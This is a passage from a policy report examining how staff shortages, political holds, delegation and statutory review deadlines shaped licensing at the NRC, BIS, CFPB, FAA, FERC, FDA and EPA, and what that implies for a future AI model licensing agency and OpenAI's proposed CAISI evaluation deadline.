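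Both accounts are obviously biased, since NRC staff had reason to blame applicants and the institute's members pay the fees. A Korean application is a better test. In 2013 the NRC refused to start reviewing the APR1400 because the application was incomplete. It accepted a fuller version in March 2015 and finished the safety review in September 2018, taking the 42 months it had planned.

The evidence suggests that incomplete applications and changing designs usually determined how quickly licensing went, while the depth of review had more effect on the cost. Reviewers could have worked faster by asking fewer questions, but hiring more reviewers would not have made applicants answer sooner. To avoid similar delays, an AI agency could refuse to accept an application until the developer had committed to one version of the model and supplied all its own test results.

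### Congress and the president push for speed

The ADVANCE Act became law in July 2024. It required the NRC to license reactors more efficiently, simplify environmental reviews, cut fees for advanced designs and change its mission statement. The agency had completed 30 of 36 planned steps by the end of November 2025, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *December Regulatory Implementation Summary* (2025). Companies developing advanced reactors now pay the NRC $154 an hour instead of $337.

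In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), through Executive Order 14300, to set fixed deadlines of at most 18 months for deciding whether a company may build and operate a new reactor, and at most 12 months for deciding whether an existing reactor may keep operating. The NRC may extend a deadline only if the applicant is at fault. If the NRC misses a deadline, the applicant does not automatically get a licence, but the NRC may not charge it fees above a fixed cap.

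The caps took effect on 1 October 2026, before the NRC had written the deadlines into its regulations. In July it had proposed a 553-page overhaul of its licensing rules, which *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) called possibly the most consequential in a generation.

Some companies and members of the public warned the NRC that caps would make its staff avoid work likely to exceed them and give applicants a reason to stall. The NRC replied that the caps would lead reviewers to find important safety problems early. Both effects are plausible. A reviewer who finds a serious flaw in month 16 has more reason to let it pass than one who finds it in month three.

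### Faster reviews with fewer people

The NRC had a net loss of about 500 employees between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*. That is somewhat under a fifth of its staff. In the first half of fiscal 2026, the agency hired 17 people while 289 left, its report to Congress shows.

The ADVANCE Act gave the NRC new powers to hire directly, pay more and award bonuses. GAO found that by July 2026 the agency had used only the bonus power, giving $335,000 to 18 employees. The NRC told Congress in 2025 that it had made 27 direct hires since October 2024. Both can be true if the NRC made those hires under older government-wide powers.

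Despite the losses, the NRC approved three advanced reactor projects in 2026. In March it approved TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, after staff finished the safety review in about 18 months instead of the planned 27. In September it let the Tennessee Valley Authority build a small reactor at Clinch River after a 14-month review, four months ahead of schedule (Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor*, 2026). Long Mott, a four-reactor plant for a Dow chemical site in Texas, received its permit in November on an 18-month schedule (Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years*, 2026).

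Reviews of new reactors therefore became faster while the agency shrank. But the three projects received only construction permits, and each needs an operating licence before it can run. Clinch River's 14-month review is not directly comparable with Vogtle's 48-month review, because Vogtle's licence covered both construction and operation. The return to two-stage licensing also means the NRC could again require changes to a plant already under construction.

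Kairos, which is building small demonstration reactors in Tennessee, offers a fairer comparison. The NRC took about two years to review its first construction permit application, approved in December 2023, and about 14 months to review a similar pair of reactors, approved in November 2024. That improvement came before the executive order and most of the departures, and it suggests that experience with a design and its developer greatly shortens reviews.

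Other changes probably helped too. August (2026) reports in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* that a spokeswoman credited Long Mott's early safety review to a core team of technical experts and close work with the applicant. Clinch River already had an approved site. An NRC official said AI tools were shortening reviews by months, according to Graham (2026) in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*.

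Faster reviews could also be shallower. The NRC bills by the hour, so it has records that would show whether they are, but the totals it publishes are not detailed enough to tell. It billed $213 million in hourly and other service fees in fiscal 2025 and $86 million in the first half of 2026, a drop of about a fifth in the yearly rate. Staff may have spent fewer hours on applications, but the lower hourly rate for advanced reactors began in the same period and would have reduced the bills even if the hours had stayed the same.

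The NRC expects many more applications, which will be a harder test of its capacity. Its proposed budget for fiscal 2027 is $892.3 million, 8% less than in 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing*. A smaller agency can speed up three favoured projects by moving its best people onto them, but it would have more trouble doing so for 20.

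### The dispute over safety

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the recent reviews were rigorous and predictable. Supporters add that the new designs rely less on pumps and operators to prevent an accident. The Nuclear Energy Institute argued in 2018 that excessive detail could harm safety by drawing engineers' attention away from the most important systems.

Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, accused the NRC of rushing the Kemmerer review to meet a political timetable. He objected that the plant lacks a conventional containment building and that the agency had postponed some safety questions until the operating licence review. Construction permits normally allow this, but refusing a licence becomes harder once a company has spent billions on the plant.

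President Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025. The agency's Office of the Inspector General later put modernising regulation "while ensuring regulatory integrity" first on its list of the NRC's challenges. In *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), GAO reported that the NRC had carried out none of the nine high-priority recommendations GAO had identified a year earlier.

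None of the three new plants has operated, so they have no safety records to compare. Even decades of operation might not show whether a shorter review missed something, because serious reactor accidents are rare. For now, outsiders can judge only the quality of the reviews, for example by asking independent engineers to repeat parts of them.

### What the reactor stall suggests about licensing AI

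Nuclear power is weak evidence that a small review staff can stop a technology, but better evidence that unpredictable rules can discourage investment when projects take years and depend on borrowed money. That risk is smaller for AI models. Vogtle's first new reactor took 11 years to go from licence to commercial operation, while OpenAI released flagship models about nine weeks apart in 2026. If a new rule made one model unusable, its developer could still use the same chips to train another.

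In another respect, licensing could hold back AI more than it held back reactors. Utilities left 12 of their 14 reactor licences unused, so faster approval would have added little electricity. AI developers have eager customers and would probably use almost every licence they could get, so a similar queue could delay models that people were waiting to buy.

The growth in the depth of nuclear reviews also suggests that staffing plans based on a fixed review length could fall short. Fifty evaluators could handle 17 AI licence applications a year only if each review stayed at about ten weeks. If the work per review grew fourfold, as the cost of reactor design reviews nearly did, the agency would need more than 130 evaluators to keep up. Long reviews are easier to justify for reactors, whose certificates now last 40 years, than for AI models, which may have successors within months.

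South Korea kept building reactors during the US stall. In the United States, suppliers closed and skilled workers retired, which made it harder to start building again. Congress and the president ended the slow licensing system after decades of complaints, changing the NRC's fees, deadlines and leadership in about two years.

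## What funding fights, hiring limits and delegation did to other regulators

When a regulator is short of staff, companies that need its permission tend to wait longer, while those it can restrain only by taking action against them tend to face less restraint. Delegating work to the companies keeps approvals moving but weakens the check. Four American cases illustrate this: the export-control bureau, the consumer finance bureau, the aviation agency and an energy commission that had too few members to vote. The cases were chosen for their differences, so they show what a shortage can do but not how often. In the first two, political orders caused much of what might look like the effect of a shortage.

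### The export-licence backlog

Exporters need approval from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship many products with both civilian and military uses, including advanced AI chips. Its licensing officers examine each application and usually consult the Defense, Energy and State departments. The rules give the bureau 90 days to decide a case or refer it to the president, but the exporter must still wait if the bureau takes longer.

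The bureau's licensing staff were already stretched before 2025. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that the unit that issues licences had 217 funded posts in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024. Meanwhile, the applications it processed rose by 53%, to 37,943 in 2023, which raised the load per post from about 114 to about 174. The bureau's total budget roughly doubled to about $190 million, but most of the new posts went to enforcement and to a new office that polices foreign communications technology.

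The licensing unit then lost nearly a fifth of its staff, including at least 15 licensing officers, according to a Bloomberg investigation republished by TTNews as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. New people took over ten of the unit's 12 most senior posts. Congress raised the bureau's budget by 23% for fiscal 2026, but most of the increase was for enforcement.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, the average decision took 60 days in 2024 and 62 days in 2025. The average was 38 days in fiscal 2023, so on the official figures nearly all of the slowdown had happened by the end of 2024, before the staff losses. Critics usually compare the 2025 figure with the 2023 one, which makes the new administration look responsible for the slowdown.

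Like the FDA's figures for 2025, however, the official average leaves out applications that are still waiting. If an agency decided 90 applications in 30 days each and left another ten untouched for a year, it would report an average of 30 days. Exporters describe much longer waits. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed firms in early 2026, and 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) found that 31% had licences pending for one to two years. Each survey had only 31 respondents. They were recruited through, or belonged to, trade associations that want faster licensing, so the typical exporter probably waited less.

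The bureau processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than in 2023. Bloomberg's sources said decisions fell by 25% between 2024 and 2025, while new applications fell by 15%. If the bureau had kept up with applications in 2024, those figures would mean its backlog grew by about 4,000 in 2025. This is consistent with a Reuters report published by Marine Link, *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025), in which one official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades.

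### Staff shortage or political hold

The stage at which applications stopped helps to show whether the cause was a shortage of examiners or a political hold. With too few examiners, applications should queue before anyone opens them, whereas a political hold can stop an application after the examiners have finished.

Many applications stopped for political reasons. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that a political appointee began reviewing licence applications in February 2025 and that the bureau put many new ones on hold. Bloomberg found that officers had instructions to suspend all processing and that the pause lasted for months. Jeffrey Kessler, who became under secretary in March, then insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every licence, according to several of Bloomberg's sources. The bureau handles more than a hundred applications a day, so five minutes on each would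 take over eight hours. Kessler has a computer system to speed up the checks, and he told companies that complained to call him directly.

Applications involving China show the clearest signs of being held up deliberately. Several firms told CSIS that these cases were waiting at the final approval stage for a policy decision. Firms that mainly exported to China reported a median review of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the others, though there were only seven others. In July 2025 the government assured Nvidia that it would license sales of its H20 chip to China, but by the end of the month it had issued no licences. More examiners would not have helped Nvidia, because officials had already announced the decision.

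Some evidence also points to a real shortage. Firms told CSIS that applications waited a long time before the bureau assigned them to an officer, and that too few officers understood semiconductors. The 135-day median for firms that mainly sell elsewhere is also well over the legal limit. A semiconductor trade group found that licences to ship chips to allies such as Canada and Japan took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025.

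The government shutdown late that year closed the bureau for 43 days, about 12% of the year, and is a third explanation for the fall in decisions. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that tighter control from the top had caused no backlog. That is hard to believe after a pause of several months, but the public figures do not show exactly how much of the delay each cause produced. Most likely, political control caused the longest waits, while the loss of experienced staff slowed ordinary cases and made it harder to recover from the pause.

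In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Commerce Department whether reduced staffing or Kessler's personal reviews explained the delays. A bipartisan bill described by Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee would require decisions within 90 days and order an outside audit. An audit that recorded how long each application spent at each stage could answer Warren's question.

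All three proposals in Congress would put an AI agency in the same department. Its head would have ample time to review 17 applications a year personally, so a delay at that level would reflect a reluctance to decide, and hiring evaluators would not shorten it.

### The consumer bureau's funding fight

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes rules for lenders, examines them and sues those that break the law. Most financial products do not need its approval, so a lender can keep charging an unlawful fee until the bureau, a state or a customer sues.

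Congress tried to protect the CFPB from annual budget fights by letting it draw money from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap. A payday lenders' association argued that this was unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in May 2024. After the ruling, the bureau's director still decided how much to request.

In February 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). He told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter and ordered employees to stop most of their work. The CFPB then had about 1,700 staff and more than $700 million in reserve. Over the following months it dropped about 20 lawsuits, including a case against Capital One for allegedly depriving savers of $2 billion in interest. It also planned to halve its examinations of companies. The bureau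 still had its lawyers and its money, so the first collapse in enforcement resulted from orders rather than a shortage of staff or funds.

The administration then tried to make the reduction permanent. In April it sent layoff notices to about 1,500 people, which would have left a staff of about 200, but Judge Amy Berman Jackson blocked the plan. In July Congress lowered the cap on the bureau's funding from 12% to 6.5% of a measure of the Federal Reserve's expenses. For fiscal 2025, 12% was $823 million and 6.5% was about $446 million. The bureau's workload was also growing. Consumers had filed more than three million complaints in 2024, nearly twice as many as the year before.

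A legal argument about the word "earnings" almost cut off the rest of the CFPB's funding. The law lets the bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and in November 2025 the Justice Department concluded that this meant profits. The Federal Reserve was operating at a loss, so on that reading the CFPB could draw nothing. According to America's Credit Unions' *Court rules against administration’s attempt to withhold CFPB funding*, the administration expected the bureau to run out of money in early 2026 and planned to move its enforcement cases to the Justice Department.

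Fortune (2025) reported that Jackson rejected the argument on 30 December and called it an "unsupported and transparent attempt" to starve the bureau. Jackson read "earnings" as all of the Federal Reserve's revenue. According to a commentary in Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), this reading was wrong and raised its own constitutional problem. Consumer Finance Monitor also noted that in March 2026 a second judge, Edward Davila, ordered the administration to keep requesting whatever funding the director considered reasonably necessary, with no end date. The federal appeals court in Washington also sided with the employees' union against the mass layoffs, according to American Banker's *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*.

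These rulings kept the CFPB in existence but did not restore its lawsuits. Since the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Heckler v. Chaney*, courts have generally refused to review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, so a judge who orders an agency to keep its staff usually cannot make them sue anyone.

Other enforcers filled part of the gap. New York's attorney general sued Capital One in May 2025 over the same savings accounts, and in August sued the company behind the payment network Zelle, another company the CFPB had stopped pursuing. But a state case mainly protects that state's residents, and few states have the staff to replace a national regulator.

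The funding fight shows that a permanent fee on developers would protect an AI agency from a hostile Congress, but not from a director who declined to collect or spend the money. The law would have to set the amount and require the director to collect it.

### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

A manufacturer may not sell a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. For decades the FAA has let manufacturers' employees do part of this work. Since 2009, Boeing has chosen and managed the employees who check its designs on the government's behalf, under the Organization Designation Authorization programme.

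In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do the delegated work itself. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 people to oversee some 1,500 Boeing employees in the delegated programme, or about 33 each, and many of those employees knew the aircraft far better than the officials did.

The FAA delegated more to Boeing as the 737 MAX project went on, from 28 of 87 certification plans early in the project to 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. One of those plans covered MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful without key FAA engineers knowing.

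Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights that crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical, which helped it avoid closer review, according to the committee's findings quoted by Good Morning America.

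That classification matters because a regulator with few engineers has to choose which parts of a design its own staff will examine. If the applicant's description guides that choice, the applicant can steer attention away from the greatest danger without falsifying any tests. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and taken too small a part in the work, to judge Boeing's plans independently. The panel also concluded that delegation was not unsafe in itself.

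More staff would not have solved every problem. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Engineers inside companies faced pressure too. One told the Senate Commerce Committee about having to prepare General Electric engines to pass their tests and also test them for the FAA. Stephen Dickson, who led the FAA after the crashes, denied that the certification system was broken but accepted that it could improve.

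Congress had encouraged delegation until shortly before the first crash. A law of 5 October 2018 required the FAA to fully delegate approved functions unless it found a reason not to. In December 2020 Congress tightened the rules with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the people a large manufacturer selects for delegated work, and assign its own safety advisers to them. It may not delegate certain critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions behind them, including how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and managers who pressure delegated engineers face penalties. The Act also authorised money to hire more specialists.

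Certification then slowed. Two other versions of the aircraft, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, still lacked approval at the end of 2025, years after Boeing had hoped to deliver them. Closer review was part of the reason, but Boeing also had to redesign an engine de-icing system that could overheat.

Private AI assessors would differ from Boeing's delegated engineers, who worked for Boeing, if an independent company employed them. But an AI agency with too few experts to question the assessors' reports would have the same problem as the FAA. It would need enough evaluators to decide for itself which dangers to examine and to notice when a developer changed a model after the assessor had tested it.

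### A commission without a quorum

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides whether companies may build natural gas pipelines between states. It normally has five commissioners, and at least three must take part in a decision. When its former chairman, Norman Bay, left on 3 February 2017, only two remained. The commission kept its staff of about 1,500 and a budget of about $350 million, which it recovers from the industry.

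For six months FERC's staff could review major pipelines, but the commission lacked the quorum to approve them. The NEXUS pipeline, a $2 billion project to carry gas from Ohio to Michigan, had received its final environmental review in November 2016, but FERC did not approve it until 25 August 2017, about two weeks after new commissioners restored the quorum. Staff finished the environmental reviews of two larger projects, the Mountain Valley and Atlantic Coast pipelines, that summer. Those projects lost less time because much of their review took place while the commission could not vote.

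The commissioners prepared for the gap in the last days before Bay left by approving several projects, including the $4.2 billion Rover pipeline, and giving senior staff the power to handle routine matters. Staff also used their existing powers. In May, they ordered Rover's builders not to start any more drilling of the kind that had spilled about two million gallons of drilling fluid in an Ohio wetland. FERC could therefore still restrain a company that already had permission, but it could not give permission to a new one.

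By contrast, a utility's proposed electricity rate takes effect by law after 60 days unless FERC acts, so a complete standstill would have let new rates through unexamined. The commissioners avoided this by authorising staff to suspend rates or accept them subject to refunds.

If a commission had to vote on each AI licence, a few resignations could leave it without a quorum and stop every release, even if hundreds of evaluators were ready to work. A single administrator avoids the quorum problem, but one person can also hold up decisions, as Kessler's role at BIS shows. Congress could reduce both risks by letting a senior career official decide applications when the political posts are empty.

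### Where the pattern holds and where it fails

| Agency | Staff | Money | Work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Down 19% since 2024 | Up 23% for fiscal 2026, mostly for enforcement | About 30,500 licence applications processed in 2025 | Long delays for many exporters |
| CFPB | About 1,700 before the cuts | Cap lowered by nearly half | Over 3 million complaints in 2024 | About 20 lawsuits dropped |
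| FAA | About 45 supervising Boeing | $1.8 billion a year more to end delegation | 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX | Approval in 2017, then two fatal crashes |
| FERC | About 1,500, but two commissioners | About $350 million | Major pipeline applications | No approvals for six months |

The contrast between giving permission and taking action applies better to individual powers than to whole agencies, because one agency can have both kinds. BIS issues licences, but it also restricts foreign companies by adding them to a blacklist called the Entity List. It added 465 names in 2023 but, according to Warren's letter, none between October 2025 and July 2026. While American exporters waited for permission, foreign companies that might have been listed could keep buying many products without a licence. A shortage may not explain the lack of new listings either. The letter cites a Reuters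 report that the administration had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks.

An overloaded licensing agency can also move quickly for selected applicants. In November 2026 the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licence records for Nvidia and AMD chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The records covered 879,868 chips approved for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). The approvals took place within six months (CNA, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). It is unclear how many of the chips reached China.

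Such volumes are possible because one decision can cover a very large sale. BIS authorised 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries alone. In late 2025 it approved chips worth about $1 billion for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Rep. Meeks's office. The number of pending applications is therefore a poor measure of how much technology is waiting. An AI agency could have a long queue of minor models and still have approved the most important one.

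Several firms told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of their applications. Small companies are less able to pay for this, so a backlog can shift business towards large ones even if the agency does not mean to favour them.

Governments can also remove the need for permission. In 2026 BIS changed the status of the United Arab Emirates so that G42, an Emirati AI company, could receive advanced chips without a licence. In December 2022 Congress did something similar for Boeing's MAX 7 and MAX 10, which had missed the 2020 law's deadline that month for being certified without a modern cockpit alert system. It exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

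A short-staffed AI agency could also concentrate on a few projects, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did with advanced reactors in 2026. Exemptions and priority reviews would then let the best-connected companies continue at nearly full speed while the shortage of evaluators slowed their competitors.

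## Review deadlines and what happens when they are missed

The effect of a review deadline depends on what happens when the agency misses it. Exporters have to keep waiting when the export-control bureau misses its 90-day limit, while a utility's new electricity rate takes effect if the energy commission does nothing for 60 days.

### Targets, duties and defaults

The weakest type of deadline is a target that an agency sets for itself or agrees with industry, like the FDA's review dates since 1992. An agency that misses a target faces no penalty unless its funding depends on its performance.

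A deadline in a statute creates a legal duty, so an applicant can sue an agency that misses it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, federal courts can order an agency to take action that it has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". To decide whether a delay is unreasonable, judges usually apply the TRAC test, from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, a 1984 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. It has six parts:

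- The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
- A timetable in the statute can help define what is reasonable.
- Delay is harder to excuse when human health is at stake than when only money is.
- The court considers how speeding up one case would affect the agency's other work.
- The court considers whom the delay harms, and how badly.
- The court can find a delay unreasonable even if the agency acted in good faith.

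An agency short of staff has a good defence when it is sued over a missed deadline, because judges consider its other work. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), Barr, a maker of generic drugs, complained that the FDA was missing a 180-day limit set by Congress. The appeals court agreed that the agency was late but refused to order a faster decision, because moving Barr to the front of the queue would only delay other companies. An AI developer waiting for an evaluator could get the same answer, though some other appeals courts are stricter when Congress has set a fixed date.

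Even a successful lawsuit normally gets the applicant a decision, not an approval. In 2012 the Washington court went further when it gave the State Department four months to rule on an Iranian exile group's request to come off the terrorist list. The court warned that it would remove the group itself if the department missed that deadline. The department took the group off the list just before the deadline.

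Congress can also write into the law that a missed deadline counts as an approval (deemed approval) or a refusal (deemed denial). Deemed denial can help the applicant, because a refusal is easier to challenge in court than silence. For example, a person seeking compensation from the federal government can treat six months of silence as a denial and sue. Deemed denial would help an AI developer less, because a judge has no means of testing a model and would probably send an unexplained refusal back to the same overloaded agency.

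### Stopping the clock

Most deadlines run from the day the agency has a complete application, and the agency usually decides what counts as complete. Suppose an AI agency has 60 days to decide. On day 50 it asks for missing test results, and the developer takes 30 days to supply them. If the request pauses the clock, the decision is due on day 90. If it restarts the clock, the decision is due on day 140, and the agency can ask again before then.

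Such requests can be reasonable, as when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned away an incomplete Korean reactor application. But an overloaded agency can also use them to gain time, and outsiders will find it hard to tell the difference.

Sometimes the applicant helps the regulator avoid a deadline. Under the Clean Water Act, a state that does not act on a dam owner's request for a water-quality certificate within a year loses its power to block the dam's federal licence. California and Oregon avoided this for more than a decade through an agreement with the owner of dams on the Klamath River, under which the owner withdrew and resubmitted the same request every year. In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that the states had lost their power. A few months later, Oregon refused a certificate for the Jordan Cove gas terminal, citing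 missing information, and told the company that it could apply again. One case does not prove that the ruling caused the refusal, but states that can no longer extend the deadline this way have an obvious reason to refuse.

Agencies have evaded deemed denial too. If the energy commission does not act on an objection to a gas pipeline within 30 days, the objection counts as denied and the objector can go to court. The commission routinely issued orders within the 30 days that only gave it more time. Landowners could not sue while it deliberated, though construction could sometimes begin. The Washington court ended the practice in 2020.

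### The 60-day drug rule and thalidomide

In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans. Congress responded with the 1938 Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. The FDA could postpone that date to 180 days after filing, but it had to offer the company a hearing before refusing a drug.

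In September 1960 Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. The agency gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined a month earlier. She was one of seven full-time doctors reviewing new drugs, along with four part-timers.

Shortly before the 60 days ended, Kelsey told Merrell that its application was incomplete because the evidence of safety was inadequate. Each resubmission started a new 60-day period, and each time Kelsey found the evidence insufficient. Merrell contacted the FDA about 50 times and complained to her superiors. In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients taking thalidomide. She asked Merrell about it, and later asked for evidence that the drug was safe during pregnancy.

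That November, doctors in West Germany linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies, and its German maker withdrew it. Merrell withdrew its American application in March 1962, about 18 months after filing. Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had few cases, and most of them arose because Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called research, which did not need approval. An AI release licence would have the same gap if it exempted trial programmes for selected customers.

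Kelsey's success depended on her willingness to keep objecting under pressure. If she had been ill or too busy to write before the 60th day, Merrell could have started selling the drug. In October 1962 Congress removed that danger by requiring FDA approval before a drug could be sold. It also gave the agency 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but if the agency missed that deadline, the company still had to wait.

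The new rule may also have kept many new drugs off the market. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market had fallen by more than half since 1962, and he blamed the law for most of the decline. But the same law made companies prove that their drugs worked, so the decline does not show how much the change of default contributed.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

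Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The EPA could extend the review to 180 days. If it took no action, the company could start production.

Companies did not have to test a chemical before notifying the EPA, and GAO reported in 2005 that about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. The EPA had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the 32,000 chemicals it had reviewed since 1979. It stopped reviewing most of the others within weeks, often after comparing their structure with that of known chemicals. This kept the queue short but left the agency with little evidence about many of the chemicals it let through.

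In June 2016 Congress kept the 90-day limit but required the EPA to make a formal finding on every new chemical. The company must now wait for that finding even if the deadline passes. The EPA says it had previously made such findings for only about a fifth of notices.

| | Before June 2016 | After June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| If the EPA does nothing for 90 days | The company may start production | The company must wait, and the EPA owes it a refund of the fee |
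| Notices needing a formal finding | About 20% | All |
| Speed | Most reviews ended within weeks | Fewer than 10% finished within 90 days, according to GAO |
| Chemicals under review | About 300, the EPA's normal caseload | More than 600 in early 2017, and 504 overdue in May 2025 |

In August 2017 the EPA announced that it had eliminated the backlog, meaning that its caseload had returned to normal. The later figure shows that the delays came back, although it counts only overdue cases and so is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

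Staffing did not grow with the workload. In *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), GAO found that gaps in workforce planning had contributed to the missed deadlines. The EPA asked for 449 staff and $124 million for all its work under the law in fiscal 2023, about twice its previous funding. In May 2025 it announced that more than 130 additional specialists would work on overdue chemical and pesticide reviews.

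The 2016 law also required far more findings, so the new default was not the only cause of the delays. But under the new default, a shortage of staff led to a queue that companies could see and complain about, whereas under the old one it would have led to less scrutiny.

The refund has done little to prevent delay. The EPA does not owe one if the company held up the review, and a company can agree to suspend the review period. It has good reason to agree if it expects that refusing would lead to a restrictive order.

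### Wireless equipment and building permits

A 2012 US law requires local governments to approve changes to existing mobile-phone masts if the changes do not substantially alter the masts' size. Two years later, the Federal Communications Commission gave local governments 60 days to decide. If they miss the deadline, the company can claim its permit by letter. They have 30 days to tell a company that its application is incomplete, and must list what is missing and cite the rule that requires it. Doing so pauses the 60-day clock without resetting it.

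Some cities then required meetings or other steps before accepting an application. In 2020 the FCC ruled that the 60 days begin once a company has taken the first required step and submitted its documents.

Deemed approval suits these permits because the law already requires cities to grant them. For new masts, which a city can refuse, the FCC set a limit of 150 days, but companies had to sue if the city missed it. The wireless industry had wanted time limits because, it complained in 2008, more than 760 of about 3,300 pending applications were over a year old. Those figures predate the limits, so they do not measure how well the limits worked.

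California has had deemed approval for building projects since the Permit Streamlining Act of 1977. A city has 30 days to check whether an application is complete, and if it does not reply, the application counts as complete. But the deadline for a decision starts only after the city finishes its environmental review, so a slow review postpones it. The public must also be notified before an automatic approval, because neighbours have a right to be heard. These conditions make the rule hard for builders to use.

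In 2022, California's housing department reported that San Francisco took 523 days on average to approve a housing project. The Act did not guarantee quick decisions, though they might have been slower without it.

A city that is about to miss a deadline can also refuse a project to avoid approving it automatically. A builder who expects this may agree to an extension. Data on how often cities refuse projects for this reason are scarce, partly because these refusals look like any others.

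In 2025, California began letting builders of small housing projects hire a licensed private professional to check their building plans if the city needs more than about a month to do it. This deals with a shortage of city staff without treating a missed deadline as approval, but the builder chooses and pays the person checking the plans.

### Effects on the rest of an agency's work

An agency can speed up a task that has a deadline by moving staff from other tasks. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) examined two decades of federal rulemaking and found that legal deadlines made agencies only modestly faster. Agencies facing a deadline were also more likely to issue rules without first asking for public comments. Congress may set deadlines for rules that are already urgent, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference the deadlines caused.

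Writing rules is different from reviewing applications, but an AI agency would face the same choice about staff. If its reviews had deadlines and its other work did not, managers would be tempted to assign reviews to the people who build new tests or monitor released models. The reviews might finish on time for a year or two, until the tests became too easy for the latest models.

### OpenAI's proposed deadline

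In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal AI law, OpenAI proposed that the most capable models undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. The requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. The law would set a time limit for the evaluation, but OpenAI did not suggest a number of days. If CAISI missed the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model "without penalty".

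OpenAI wants to protect "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a series of models and learning from how people use each one. It also argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise instead of a single gatekeeper, so developers should be free to use outside testers before or during CAISI's review.

A developer that released a model unevaluated might still lose federal business, because the blueprint would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. If an outside tester's evaluation did not count as recognised, the developer could sell to the public but not to the government. It would also remain liable for severe harm.

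The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the deadline would remove the check when CAISI was busiest. It accepts the value of not letting a government office censor releases, and thinks publishing the findings would work for most risks. But neither publication nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe. The institute recommends either tying CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations or replacing automatic permission with something like a time-limited extension.

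How much an extension would help depends on how close the agency is to its limit. The table uses the simple queueing model of an agency that can finish 30 reviews a year. It assumes a three-month deadline and a two-month extension, and that the agency finishes every review in order of arrival, even after the deadline has passed.

| Applications per year | Undecided after three months | Undecided after the extension |
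|---|---|---|
| 24 | 22% | 8% |
| 27 | 47% | 29% |
| 29 | 78% | 66% |
| 36 | Eventually nearly all | Eventually nearly all |

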